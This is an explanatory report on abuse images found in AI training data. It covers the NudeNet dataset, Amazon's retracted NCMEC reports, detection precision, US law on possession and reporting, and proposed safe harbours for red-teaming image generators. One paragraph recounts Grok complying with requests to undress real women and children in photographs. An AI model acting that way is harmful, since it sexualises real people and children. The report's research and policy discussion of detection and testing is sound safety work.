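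Whether such a university has committed a crime depends on the country and on what its staff knew. Section 163.1 of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985) punishes possession of abuse images with up to 10 years in prison. Accessing them is a separate offence only if done "knowingly", and Canadian courts generally require knowledge for possession too. A research group that downloaded NudeNet in 2021 without suspecting that it contained abuse images therefore has a good defence. That defence is much weaker if the group has read C3P's announcement and still keeps the files.

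The same section protects acts that have a legitimate scientific or educational purpose and pose no undue risk of harm to minors. Training a nudity detector plausibly meets the first condition. The second would be harder to meet for a laboratory that shared copies, even by accident. BitTorrent software normally uploads pieces of a file to other users while it downloads the rest, so a university that used it may also have distributed abuse images, an offence with a maximum sentence of 14 years.

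To remove only the illegal pictures, a laboratory's staff would have to search the dataset for abuse images. Deleting the whole dataset avoids this but makes earlier experiments harder to repeat.

### Why ethics boards did not catch it

Universities have boards that review research on people before it starts, but a project using a public dataset may never reach one. Canada's national policy, *TCPS 2 (2022)*, exempts some research where other protections exist. *Research Ethics Board Exemptions*, Laurier University's guide to that policy, applies the exemption to publicly accessible information if the people in it have no reasonable expectation of privacy. Someone whose intimate picture was posted without consent surely has that expectation, and so does an abused child. Research using NudeNet should not have qualified, but a computer scientist downloading a much-cited file could easily assume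 that it did.

Ethics review does not solve the problem either. An ethics board approved the dataset of unsafe images in *Malicious Image Analysis via Vision-Language Segmentation Fusion* (2025) on condition that the people labelling it saw no illegal material such as CSAM. The researchers labelled the images themselves and confirmed that there was none. Such a condition protects labellers only if someone can check the images before the labellers open them.

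Journals and conferences did not fill the gap, and NudeNet's users were following common practice in their field. *Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research* (Cintaqia, Arya et al., 2025) reviewed 153 computer science papers that used real nude images. None discussed whether the people shown had consented. Most described no plan for deleting the images or preventing leaks, and more than half printed examples, sometimes with faces visible. A few had collection criteria loose enough to include minors.

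### Withdrawing a dataset from a torrent site

Academic Torrents took the dataset down after C3P sent it a removal notice, but existing copies remained. People who share a file by torrent have complete copies on their own computers, and anyone with a copy can pass it on by other means. Torrents also have no register of named users whom a host could ask to delete their files. C3P's list of papers may be the closest thing to such a register, but it leaves out companies and anyone who never published.

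Earlier withdrawals suggest that copies of NudeNet are likely to keep circulating. After Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a large set of photographs of faces, people kept downloading it from Academic Torrents, according to *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020). *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) reports that researchers used that dataset and another withdrawn one, DukeMTMC, hundreds of times in papers published months after their retraction. Both remained widely available on file-sharing sites and inside other datasets. Keeping those datasets mostly raised ethical and privacy concerns, but people who keep NudeNet risk prosecution, which may persuade more of them to delete it.

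Clear notices would help when a dataset is withdrawn. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports that the makers of three of six prominent withdrawn datasets gave no reason, and it recommends posting a warning where the dataset used to be. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) describes a withdrawal procedure that includes asking researchers who publish later to confirm that they have not used the old version. A conference could enforce that rule with little effort, even though nobody can take back the files already downloaded.

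### C3P's demands and the problem of hash lists

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) wants distributors and users of datasets to take reasonable steps to exclude abuse images, if necessary with help from organisations that can verify such images. It also wants distributors to give users a way to report any they find. C3P asks ethics boards to question researchers about the source of their data, and governments to regulate how AI is developed. When it made this last demand, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, had signalled little interest in a regulation-focused approach and was planning a bill on privacy and data, Taylor reports.

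The difficulty in checking NudeNet is getting access to hash lists or matching tools, not computing power. At the rate that ruled out a full scan of LAION-5B, PhotoDNA could have checked all 700,000 pictures in 39 hours. Child-protection organisations do not publish their hash lists, partly because an offender could use one to learn which pictures will escape detection. NCMEC shares its list with companies, and IWF's *Image Intercept*, a matching tool for small businesses, is meant for protecting online platforms. These services are not designed for a university laboratory or a lone developer with a folder of downloaded pictures.

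For *Evaluation without Generation* (2026), a study of image generators specialised in harmful content, researchers screened their collections of adult images with Safer, Thorn's detection product. They removed everything it flagged and promised to delete the collections on publication, but acknowledged that intimate pictures of adults who had not consented might remain.

C3P's demand is reasonable for distributors but hard on individual users, who often cannot comply without an outside partner. It would be more efficient for the host to check each dataset once, before offering it to anyone. A scan in 2019 could have protected everyone who later downloaded NudeNet from the images already on the lists, and repeat scans would have caught others as the lists grew.

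### Whether to keep using the classifier

Researchers still use NudeNet's software, and many papers on making image generators safer use it to count how often a model still produces nudity. In one test in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), it flagged 2,700 of 4,000 pictures from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. An existing removal method, ACE, cut that to 227, and a version trained with NudeNet's guidance cut it to 18. A detector that guides the training is a poor measure of the result, so the main experiment used a different detector for evaluation.

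The case for continuing to use NudeNet is that the software can do some good and does not circulate the photographs it was trained on. It returns scores and boxes, and unlike an image generator, it cannot produce a likeness of a victim. Before C3P's findings, McDonald, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *(Mis)use of Nude Images in Research*, advised researchers to use an existing classifier to detect nudity instead of collecting more pictures. If every laboratory abandoned NudeNet and scraped a replacement, more people would lose control of their images, and some of the new collections would probably contain abuse images too.

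Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who helped develop PhotoDNA, takes a stricter view. He told Maiberg that the victims had almost certainly not consented to the use of their images in training, and that noble ends "don't justify the means in this case." His objection applies most strongly to distributing the dataset and training new models on it. Using an existing classifier doesn't copy anyone's picture again, but its users still benefit from the wrong, and their use makes it easier for the field to continue the same practices.

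There are also practical reasons to replace NudeNet. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) treats it as a "legacy" detector and sets its classifier's threshold at 0.8 because lower settings produce a high rate of false positives. *KidsNanny* (2026), a study of child-safety filters, compares NudeNet with five other publicly available models. Switching to one of those solves the ethical problem only if someone has checked its training data. A model whose data nobody can inspect may have the same fault.

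It would be better to retrain the classifier without the suspect pictures. They make up about 0.1% of the collection, so the new classifier should work about as well, and retraining it would cost far less than retraining a large image generator. C3P or a partner would have to clean the dataset privately and hand over only the result, because a public list of the files to remove would help people find them, as with LAION's links. The software's maintainer, who says other work has left little time for the project, is already looking for help. Until a checked replacement exists, it seems defensible to use the existing classifier and disclose its origin, but not to keep the dataset.

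Removing the abuse images from NudeNet would still leave hundreds of thousands of pictures of adults who were never asked for consent. Cintaqia and colleagues propose a data trust, in which people would knowingly contribute nude images for research and have a say in how researchers use them. Such a trust could supply lawful pictures for training nudity detectors, but not images of child abuse, because no child can consent to them.

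## Amazon's scan of its training data and a million false reports

Amazon compared web images in its training data with fingerprints of known abuse images, removed the matches and reported them to NCMEC. This was roughly what C3P had asked distributors of datasets like NudeNet to do. Amazon filed 1,098,047 of these reports in 2025 and retracted all but 4,376 of them in 2026.

### The pledge and the scan

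In April 2024 Amazon signed the Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Abuse, voluntary commitments written by Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit network for people working on responsible technology. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI signed too. The commitments cover developing, deploying and maintaining models. For training data, signatories promise to avoid sources with a known risk of containing CSAM, to detect and remove any that gets in, and to report confirmed cases to the authorities. They also promise to address the mixing of children's pictures with adult sexual content, a problem that arose in the LAION case. The commitments include no accuracy target for detection and don't require signatories to record where each picture came from.

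In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon (2026) says it scanned "non-proprietary, public web data" before using it to build its models. Amazon reported scanning "billions" of items in its transparency report for 2025. The scan compared these items with a database of hashes of known abuse images of real victims. Amazon has referred to the scan's matching threshold, which suggests that the hashes were perceptual rather than cryptographic.

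Amazon reported the matches through a separate NCMEC account called Amazon AI Services. In a statement to Engadget for *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, the company said it had told NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would lack the details needed to act on them, and that a separate channel would stop them from diluting its other reports. Amazon uses a more careful process for Amazon Photos, its picture storage service, where it matches uploads with Thorn's Safer product and people verify the matches before Amazon reports them.

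### A checkbox marked "Generative AI"

According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, the CyberTipline received 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024, and 485,000 in the first half of 2025, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The New York Times published those figures in July 2025 under the headline "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* recounts that the newspaper added a correction a day later, explaining that the total also included attempts to create such material. The correction was still wrong about most of the reports, because none of Amazon's concerned AI-made images or attempts to make them.

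In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn puts much of the blame on the reporting form, which had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". NCMEC's technical documentation defines a ticked box as meaning that the file is believed to be AI-made. Companies also ticked it when they found known abuse images in training data, or when a user typed a request for such images or uploaded a known one as part of a prompt. They could explain why in a free-text field, but a company that files thousands of automated reports a day may leave it empty.

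NCMEC knew by early 2025 that companies used the box in different ways, but it still published the total without a breakdown. Lawmakers repeated the mistake. Pfefferkorn found that the press release for a Senate bill on keeping CSAM out of AI models cited the Times article as evidence that AI-made material was proliferating.

Bloomberg published the explanation on 29 January 2026. In The Star's reprint of the investigation, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training*, an Amazon spokesperson said nearly all the reports came from scanning training data and none involved AI-generated material. The spokesperson added that Amazon had chosen an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced many false positives. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, said NCMEC could do nothing with the reports because Amazon had given almost no information about where the images came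 from.

NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports had included neither the file nor its hash value, and that NCMEC had learned of the false positives only the week before. It probably took so long to find out because the files were missing. If Amazon had attached the pictures, an analyst who opened a hundred of them would have seen that almost all were innocent.

The two organisations had ample opportunity to clear this up privately. Amazon helps to fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board. Reports from Amazon's AI account had also risen from about 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day in early 2025.

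### Amazon's recount

Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Amazon and seven other companies on 8 April 2026. Amazon replied on 22 April with the results of a human review of its 2025 reports:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports from the training-data scan | 1,098,047 |
| Confirmed as CSAM after human review | 4,376 |
| Retracted as false positives | 1,093,671 |

Of the scan's 1,098,047 reports, 4,376 were right, a precision of 0.40%. The scan produced 98% of the CyberTipline reports that Amazon and its subsidiaries filed in 2025, but only about 17% of those that Amazon counts as confirmed.

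A few thousand known images among billions is roughly in line with the LAION case. LAION, also looking only for known images, found 2,236 suspect links among 5.85 billion. But the figure of 4,376 comes from Amazon's own review, and Amazon did not explain in its letter who the reviewers were or how they decided doubtful cases.

### Why rare images make most matches wrong

Known abuse images are far rarer on the web than threats are among OpenAI's prompts, so even a scan that classifies nearly every image correctly can have very low precision. Suppose, as an illustration, that a company scans ten billion images, of which 4,000 are known abuse images, and that its software finds all 4,000 but also wrongly matches one in every 10,000 innocent images. The company gets about a million false alarms along with its 4,000 correct matches. The precision is 4,000 ÷ 1,004,000, or 0.40%, although the software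 has classified 99.99% of the innocent images correctly.

The general formula is

precision = (p × r) ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of images that are abuse images, r is the recall and f is the share of innocent images that the software wrongly matches. In the example, p is 4,000 in ten billion, or one in 2.5 million. For half the matches to be right, f would have to be just as small. For 99% of them to be right, the software could wrongly match only about one innocent image in 250 million.

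Amazon has not published the scan's error rate, but its figures allow a rough estimate. The scan wrongly matched about one innocent item in 1,800 if "billions" meant two billion, or about one in 9,000 if it meant ten billion. Either rate might look excellent in a laboratory test on a few thousand pictures, which would produce a handful of mistakes at most.

### Setting the threshold, and who pays for mistakes

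With perceptual hashes, the threshold is the amount of difference between two fingerprints that the software tolerates. A strict limit misses copies that somebody has cropped or recoloured. A loose one catches more of them, but it also matches unrelated pictures that happen to have a similar pattern of light and dark. With invented error rates, the ten billion images might divide like this:

| Threshold | Abuse images found, out of 4,000 | False alarms | Precision |
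|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3,200 | 10 | 99.7% |
| Medium | 3,800 | 10,000 | 27.5% |
| Loose | 4,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.4% |

The loose threshold finds 200 more abuse images than the medium one but adds 990,000 false alarms, or 4,950 for each extra image. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the company does with a match.

If the company only removes the matched pictures from its training data, the loose threshold makes sense. Discarding a million innocent pictures shrinks the data by 0.01%, whereas missing an abuse image means training on the record of a child's abuse and continuing to hold an illegal file.

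When the company also reports each match, NCMEC has to process the false alarms and police may have to look at them. The Washington Times (2026) describes false positives as overwhelming investigators, who then waste resources on bogus leads. Amazon's reports lacked detail, which may have limited the waste because investigators had little to pursue. If Amazon had attached web addresses to a million unchecked matches, the owners of innocent sites might have faced removal notices or police inquiries.

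A company has little incentive to limit its reports. American law requires it to report CSAM it becomes aware of, and Techdirt notes that the criminal and reputational penalties for missing something are severe. Amazon faced almost none of the consequences of over-reporting until the press and the Senate took an interest.

Checking matches by hand before reporting them shifts the burden to the reviewers. If each of Amazon's reports took five seconds, the review took about 1,500 hours, or 38 working weeks for one person. That person would have seen a confirmed abuse image about every 21 minutes. A second automatic check can first reduce the number of matches people have to review. In the illustrative scan, a check that wrongly passed one false alarm in 1,000 and lost none of the real images would leave 1,000 false alarms and 4,000 abuse images, for a precision of 80%. Real checks will do worse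 if they make the same mistakes as the first one, which is likely when both rely on the same kind of hash.

Amazon's loose threshold was thus reasonable for cleaning its data. Its mistake was to use the same threshold for reporting without having anyone check the matches first. People at Amazon now confirm matches from the public web before the company reports them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, which summarises a letter NCMEC sent in August 2026. Amazon also told Grassley that extra filtering had substantially reduced its false positive rate, but it gave no new figure.

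### What NCMEC needs in a report

No law specifies what a company must include in a CyberTipline report, as Grassley (2026) pointed out in a letter to NCMEC, quoting NCMEC's statement. NCMEC sorts reports by how much police can do with them. A "referral" has enough information for an investigation, usually details of the user, the imagery and a possible location for the child or the offender. An "informational" report has too little information for one, or concerns an image that people have already reported many times.

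Those categories suit a social platform, which knows which account uploaded a file and from what internet address. A picture that a crawler copied from a website has no such user behind it, but a developer can still provide several useful facts:

- The picture's web address lets NCMEC ask the host to remove it. NCMEC sent more than 172,000 such notices in 2025, and removal took 2.6 days on average.
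- The date of the download matters because pages change, and a host may keep records of who uploaded a file only for a limited time.
- The file or its hash lets analysts check the match and see whether the victim is already known to them.
- The text and pictures around the image may help to identify the person who posted it.

A training pipeline can easily lose all of this except the file. The crawler has the address and the time when it saves a picture. Engineers then typically resize the pictures, pack them into large archives with their captions, delete duplicates and shuffle the order. Training requires only the picture and the caption, so the address is lost unless somebody chooses to keep it. Deleting duplicates loses more addresses, because each copy may have been on a different site and every one of those sites needs a removal notice. A developer who buys a dataset may never receive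 the addresses.

Keeping the addresses would not cost much. At 100 bytes each, ten billion of them would fit on an ordinary one-terabyte hard drive. The danger of a leak, as with LAION's links, is a better argument against keeping them, but a developer could pass on the addresses of confirmed images and then delete its own copy.

Amazon's accounts of why it lacked the information are hard to reconcile. In January 2026 the company said it did not have the data because of how it had sourced the pictures. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, NCMEC told Grassley that an Amazon representative had described systems "intentionally designed not to collect or retain information" about the content or the user. In April Amazon gave NCMEC web addresses for the confirmed images "where available", so at least some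 of the addresses had been recoverable all along. For an image that Amazon detected in early 2025, NCMEC may have waited more than a year for an address it could have used within days.

Amazon's newer reports include source addresses, file names, the files themselves and some context. NCMEC had already noticed significant improvements in early 2026.

### What other developers report

Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they scan their training data and have reported potential CSAM from it. Meta and Anthropic said that they scan theirs too. Meta would not say whether it had found any potential CSAM, and Anthropic said it had not reported any from its training data. McNulty said that the other companies' AI-related reports came in "really, really small volumes" and included details that NCMEC could pass to police.

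NCMEC's later figures do not fit that description well. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), published two months afterwards, companies other than Amazon made more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data. That is far fewer than 1.1 million, but nearly three times the number that Amazon confirmed. NCMEC did not name the companies or give the share of these reports that proved correct, so it is unclear whether these companies found more abuse images than Amazon or made fewer mistakes.

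A low number of reports is also hard to interpret. A developer that reports nothing may have clean data, a strict threshold or a poor search. To tell these apart, outsiders would need to know how many items each company scanned, which hash lists it used and how many matches a person confirmed. Amazon has disclosed roughly how many items it scanned and exactly how many matches a person confirmed, but only after a Senate inquiry.

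### Whether anyone corrected the figures

NCMEC has set Amazon's reports apart from the rest, but in late May 2026, a month after Amazon's letter, it still included them in its 2025 totals of 21.3 million reports overall and 1.5 million related to AI. It noted that Amazon's 1.1 million reports concerned training data and contained nothing actionable, but did not mention that Amazon had retracted nearly all of them. Subtracting the retracted reports would lower the overall total to about 20.3 million and the AI-related total to about 400,000.

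Politicians were also slow to adjust. On 2 March 2026 Grassley wrote that AI-related cases were "skyrocketing" and cited 440,419 reports in the first half of 2025. That figure comes from NCMEC's testimony to Congress and differs without explanation from the earlier 485,000. In the same letter he cited Bloomberg's article, but only for the danger of training on abuse images. His committee's later press releases give Amazon's false positive rate.

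By November, headlines were using a better figure of more than 400,000 AI-linked reports in 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) covers a study by Childlight, a child-safety research institute, and cautions that reports are not the same as victims or images. Radar Digital's *Child exploitation and AI* (2026) presents the same figure as a rise of more than 8,400% since 2023. Both appear to leave out Amazon's reports, since subtracting Amazon's 1.1 million from the total of 1.5 million leaves 400,000.

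Even that smaller number does not count AI-made images. NCMEC's breakdown of the reports that did not come from Amazon is as follows:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Users altering or otherwise using a CSAM file with AI, without a text prompt | more than 145,000 |
| AI involved in some way, but too little information to tell how | more than 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM by uploading a file with a text prompt | more than 30,000 |
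| CSAM found in training data | more than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | more than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | more than 3,000 |

These total about 330,000, and rounding may not explain the whole gap between that and 400,000. In June 2026, Senator Ossoff of Georgia was still asking NCMEC to define what it means for a report to have a "generative AI nexus" (Ossoff, 2026).

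Pfefferkorn concluded in January that there had never been a massive increase in AI-made abuse images. She was right about Amazon's reports, but later figures make her broader conclusion doubtful. Amazon's AI account filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If NCMEC counted all of those as AI-related, the other AI-related reports rose from about 36,000 to about 400,000 in a year. Some of that increase may come from companies reporting more diligently.

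Counts of images that people have examined are a better guide. NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-made between 2023 and 2025, while companies had marked only about 11,000 that way. The IWF, whose analysts also assess each image, found 6,310 AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026).

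## United States law on holding and testing with illegal images

A developer that finds abuse images in its training data, as Amazon did, is subject to two sets of federal rules. One makes it a crime to possess the images, and the other requires online companies to report them and then keep them for a year. Neither expressly exempts training a detector or testing whether an image generator can produce such material.

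### Possessing and making illegal images

The main possession offence for this purpose is in section 2252A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which uses the term "child pornography" for CSAM. Anyone who knowingly possesses CSAM, or knowingly accesses it to view it, faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if an image shows a child under 12. Knowingly receiving or distributing it carries five to 20 years. Attempts carry the same penalties, and people harmed by these offences can sue for damages. The section has no exception for research or safety work.

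As in Canada, the knowledge requirement protects a developer that has not noticed an abuse image in its data, but it offers much less protection once a hash match or a reviewer has identified the file.

Three offences cover making images:

- Section 2251, which opens the U.S. Code's chapter on *Sexual Exploitation and Other Abuse of Children* (2022), applies to people who use a real child to produce an image.
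- Section 2252A applies to people who turn a picture of an identifiable child into CSAM and intend to distribute it. The maximum sentence is 15 years.
- Section 1466A applies to people who produce or possess an obscene picture of a child in sexually explicit conduct, even if the child does not exist.

### The defence for one or two images

Someone charged with possession under section 2252A has a defence if they had fewer than three images and, promptly and in good faith, either took reasonable steps to destroy them or reported them to a law enforcement agency and gave it access. They must not have kept a copy or let anyone else see the images. The U.S. Code has a matching defence for obscene pictures under section 1466A. A Justice Department manual entry from 2000 describes a similar defence for section 2252, an older offence, but that defence counts "matters" containing images rather than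 the images.

This defence suits a person who finds a single picture by accident. It would not help a university that held NudeNet's nearly 680 known or suspected images, even if staff deleted them within an hour of discovering them. The university would instead have to argue that it had not known what it possessed. A student who found one picture and asked a supervisor to look at it might also lose the defence, because the supervisor is not a law enforcement agency.

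The defence also covers only possession. If the student knew what the file was when downloading it, prosecutors could charge receipt instead, which has a five-year minimum sentence and no exception for small numbers of images. They have little reason to charge someone who finds such a file and acts honestly, but that person has to rely on their discretion.

### The duty to report and the duty to keep

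Section 2258A, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires a company to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible after it gains actual knowledge of the material. The company may also report signs that someone is planning an offence. As the Amazon case showed, it can choose what to put in the report.

The duty to report applies to "providers", which Congress shortened in 2018 from "electronic communication service providers and remote computing service providers", according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. A university laboratory that downloads a dataset but runs no messaging or storage service for the public may therefore have no duty to report what it finds, although the possession law still applies to it.

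Section 2258A expressly imposes no duty on providers to monitor their users or scan for abuse images. A developer risks no fine under this section if it never checks its training data, but if it does check, it must report and store any abuse images it finds.

Congress raised the fines and lengthened the storage period in the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act:

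| | Before May 2024 | Since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Time a provider must keep the contents of a report | 90 days | 1 year |
| Maximum fine for a first knowing failure to report | $150,000 | $850,000 for providers with at least 100 million monthly users, $600,000 for others |
| Maximum fine for a later failure | $300,000 | $1,000,000 or $850,000, by the same division |

A provider must also keep any other easily accessible files that may give context. It must store everything securely, following the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The longer period helps the police. Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher who questioned NCMEC's AI figures, said in Mithani (2025), *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, that investigators had struggled to pursue cases under the old limit.

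### Whether a company may train a detector on what it keeps

After a year of reporting, a large platform may hold thousands of confirmed abuse images, the kind of data needed to train a detector. A few clauses of section 2258A determine whether the platform may use them for this purpose, but none of those clauses mentions training.

The REPORT Act added the clause that most favours training. It allows a provider to keep reported material for longer than a year "for the purpose of reducing the proliferation of online child sexual exploitation" or preventing such exploitation. A better detector serves that purpose. Congress could have written a narrower clause if it had wanted companies to keep the files only for the police.

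Another clause weighs against using the files for training. A provider must limit its employees' access to the "access necessary to comply with the requirements of this subsection", and the subsection requires only that the provider preserve the files. An engineer who copies them into a training system is not preserving them. The provision that lets providers keep material longer also refers to preserving it and does not mention using it.

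The rules on sharing are clearer. A provider may disclose the images in a report only to law enforcement or NCMEC, or in response to legal process, so it cannot pool them with a competitor's images or lend them to a university to build a common detector. The statutory section's rules on legal process also do not authorise the police to send images to a provider.

It is therefore unclear whether the law allows in-house training, and the access clause makes such training risky. A company that wrongly assumes it is allowed could face a possession charge, because the law would no longer protect its reason for holding the files.

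Some developers may avoid the problem by keeping embeddings instead of images. An embedding is a list of numbers computed from an image, like those CLIP produced in Thiel's search of LAION-5B. Kale and colleagues write that companies may in certain cases be allowed to extract embeddings from CSAM detected on their platforms and train on them. Federal law defines a visual depiction to include stored data that can be converted into an image, so the legality of this method may depend on how well someone can reconstruct an image from its embedding.

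A developer needs a partner, such as a hotline or a police force, for direct access to images. Thorn works this way, and its engineer David Rust-Smith told Mithani that this arrangement slows development. When one of Thorn's models performs badly, the engineers have to wait for the partner to look at the images and tell them what went wrong.

### Why testing an image generator may be a crime

The direct way to test whether a company's image generator will produce CSAM is red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output. If a tester's request gets past the safeguards, the model generates an image, a server stores it and it appears on the tester's screen. The tester, and perhaps the company, may then have produced, received and possessed an illegal image. Even if the safeguards block the request, the tester may have criminally attempted to obtain one.

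The defence for possessing fewer than three images is little help to testers. A serious test may involve thousands of requests, and the defence no longer applies once the tester has three illegal images. Even a tester with only one image would lose the defence by showing it to a colleague to explain how the safeguard failed.

Kale and colleagues state that prompting a model for CSAM is illegal in the United States. The law is less settled for some images, as Pfefferkorn (2024) explains in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that only appear to show a minor. It reasoned that governments may ban CSAM because making it harms a child, and that an image made without a child records no crime. Congress responded in 2003 by banning computer images "indistinguishable" from those of a real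 minor. Pfefferkorn doubts that the new wording differs meaningfully from the old. When she wrote, no court had ruled on it, perhaps because earlier software could not make such realistic images.

On her analysis, the law treats AI-made sexual images of children roughly as follows:

| What the image shows, or how someone made it | Legal position |
|---|---|
| An identifiable real child | Congress may ban it |
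| No identifiable child, but the model trained on real abuse images | Congress may ban it |
| No identifiable child, and no abuse images in the training data | Probably protected speech, unless obscene |
| Any child, real or invented, in an obscene image | Illegal under section 1466A |

A company can't safely plan a test around the third row. It may not know whether its training data contained abuse images, as the LAION case showed, and it can't be sure that a face in the output isn't a real person's. Obscenity depends partly on community standards, so the company also can't know in advance whether a jury would find an image obscene. However, prosecutors have rarely used section 1466A. Pfefferkorn found 138 federal decisions citing it, compared with 7,475 citing section 2252A.

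The U.S. Code gives defendants charged under section 2252A a defence if nobody used an actual minor to produce the image. The defence does not cover altered pictures of identifiable children, and defendants must give notice of it at least 14 days before trial. Because they can raise it only after being charged, it does not protect an innocent tester from a federal indictment.

These statutes concern pictures, so a company testing whether a chatbot will write sexual text about children faces different and generally smaller legal risks. This is probably why reform proposals focus on image generators.

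### What companies do instead

Kale and colleagues report that developers either test lawful stand-ins for illegal images or avoid such testing entirely. Mithani reports that Thorn suggests assuming a model can make sexual pictures of children if it can draw both a child and a naked adult. A company can check each ability separately without producing anything illegal.

Kale and colleagues tested the reasoning behind this rule. They trained image generators on pictures of people with blonde hair and, separately, pictures of people wearing glasses. The models could draw blonde people wearing glasses even though the training data contained none, but only above a certain amount of training data. The experiment supports Thorn's rule as a warning sign, but it cannot show whether a finished product is safe. Most commercial generators can draw children, and many have filters meant to block sexual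 requests about them. Testing with a stand-in such as glasses does not trigger those filters, so it cannot show whether they work.

The Tech Coalition, an industry group for child safety, nevertheless maintains that lawful tests give meaningful information about a system's weaknesses. Its guidance, *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), recommends that companies ask legal and child-safety experts which risks they can test directly and which they need to test using a substitute. A lawful test may still produce an illegal image by accident, so the guidance also advises companies to decide beforehand how staff will respond to the image and report it.

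The coalition has written a standard form for reporting such images to NCMEC. The form identifies the image as the product of a test, with no ordinary suspect or victim, which NCMEC's single "Generative AI" checkbox did not do. A company that files the form is telling the authorities that its own staff caused a model to make an illegal image. Section 2258A requires reports but does not excuse the conduct that produced the image.

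Another possibility is to examine a model without generating a complete image. Most image generators start with random noise and remove it in many steps. Kale and colleagues recommend research on checks that stop this process before a recognisable image appears, and on inferring a model's abilities from its internal activity. They report that nobody has yet tried the second approach for CSAM, partly because seeking out models trained on abuse images could expose researchers to legal risk.

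### Pfefferkorn's case for a safe harbour

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, a rule that would protect companies from prosecution if they test their models under stated conditions. She told Mithani that testers currently work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while offenders try everything.

Pfefferkorn mainly compares testing for CSAM to computer security research. Security researchers look for flaws by attacking systems as a criminal would, and for years they risked prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Some kept quiet about the flaws they found. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy against charging good-faith security research. Pfefferkorn thinks the department could issue a public letter taking a similar position on testing for CSAM.

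She prefers a statute because a later administration can withdraw a letter or an executive order, as President Trump did with President Biden's orders on AI. Companies could also make private agreements with the Justice Department, but negotiating them one at a time would not work for a whole industry. She suggests a short bill modeled on the REPORT Act, which passed the Senate by unanimous consent.

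The question became more urgent in December 2025, when xAI added image editing to its chatbot Grok and users asked it to undress real women and children in photographs. Grok often complied, as Pfefferkorn (2026) recounts in her New York Times essay *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Newser's *Child Pornography Laws Have a Major Flaw* (2026) quotes Pfefferkorn's call for immediate hearings and her warning that "we cannot afford years of government inaction again."

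OpenAI has since asked for much the same thing. In *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), it proposes state safe harbours for good-faith detection, research and red teaming, and federal protection for testing image models together with the Justice Department. Neither would cover negligent or reckless conduct. NCMEC's president wrote a friendly foreword but did not mention the safe harbours.

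As in security research, the law on CSAM deters careful testers more than it deters attackers. But a security researcher can usually prove a flaw exists without creating anything illegal, and can describe it in writing so that others can fix it. A successful CSAM test produces an illegal image, possibly one of a real child. A safe harbour for these tests would need rules on who sees the image, how long anyone keeps it and whether engineers may use it to improve a filter. The 2022 policy offers no guidance on those rules.

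### Objections to a safe harbour

Offenders might pose as testers. To prevent this, Pfefferkorn would protect only a company's employees and people under contract with it. That would exclude an individual who has an open-source model and claims to be doing research, but it would also exclude genuine independent researchers. An offender could still register a small company, though requiring testers to notify the Justice Department in advance and keep logs would prevent much of this abuse.

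Testing could also harm victims further. A model trained on abuse images may produce a likeness of a child who appears in them, in which case the tester has made a new sexual image of that child. Congress could forbid testers from naming real people or uploading their pictures, and require them to score the outputs automatically and delete them quickly so that few people see them. These conditions would reduce the harm but not eliminate it, because nobody can guarantee that a generated face doesn't belong to a real child. Congress would have to weigh the remaining harm against the images that offenders will make if a company releases a model with a flaw that testing could have found.

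A third difficulty is that companies allowed to test may still choose not to. *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a blog post about Pfefferkorn's essay, supports changing the law but expresses doubt that xAI has much interest in a safer model, since the company promotes Grok as "unfiltered". Pfefferkorn has heard a related complaint in Congress, where some people see any protection for testers as a favour to large technology companies that they believe deserve punishment.

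This objection is a reason to add duties to the safe harbour rather than reject it. Kale and colleagues propose that lawmakers require child-safety risk assessments before a company deploys an AI system. Such a duty would be hard to enforce while the most direct test may be a crime. Once the test is legal, a company can no longer use the law as an excuse for not running it.

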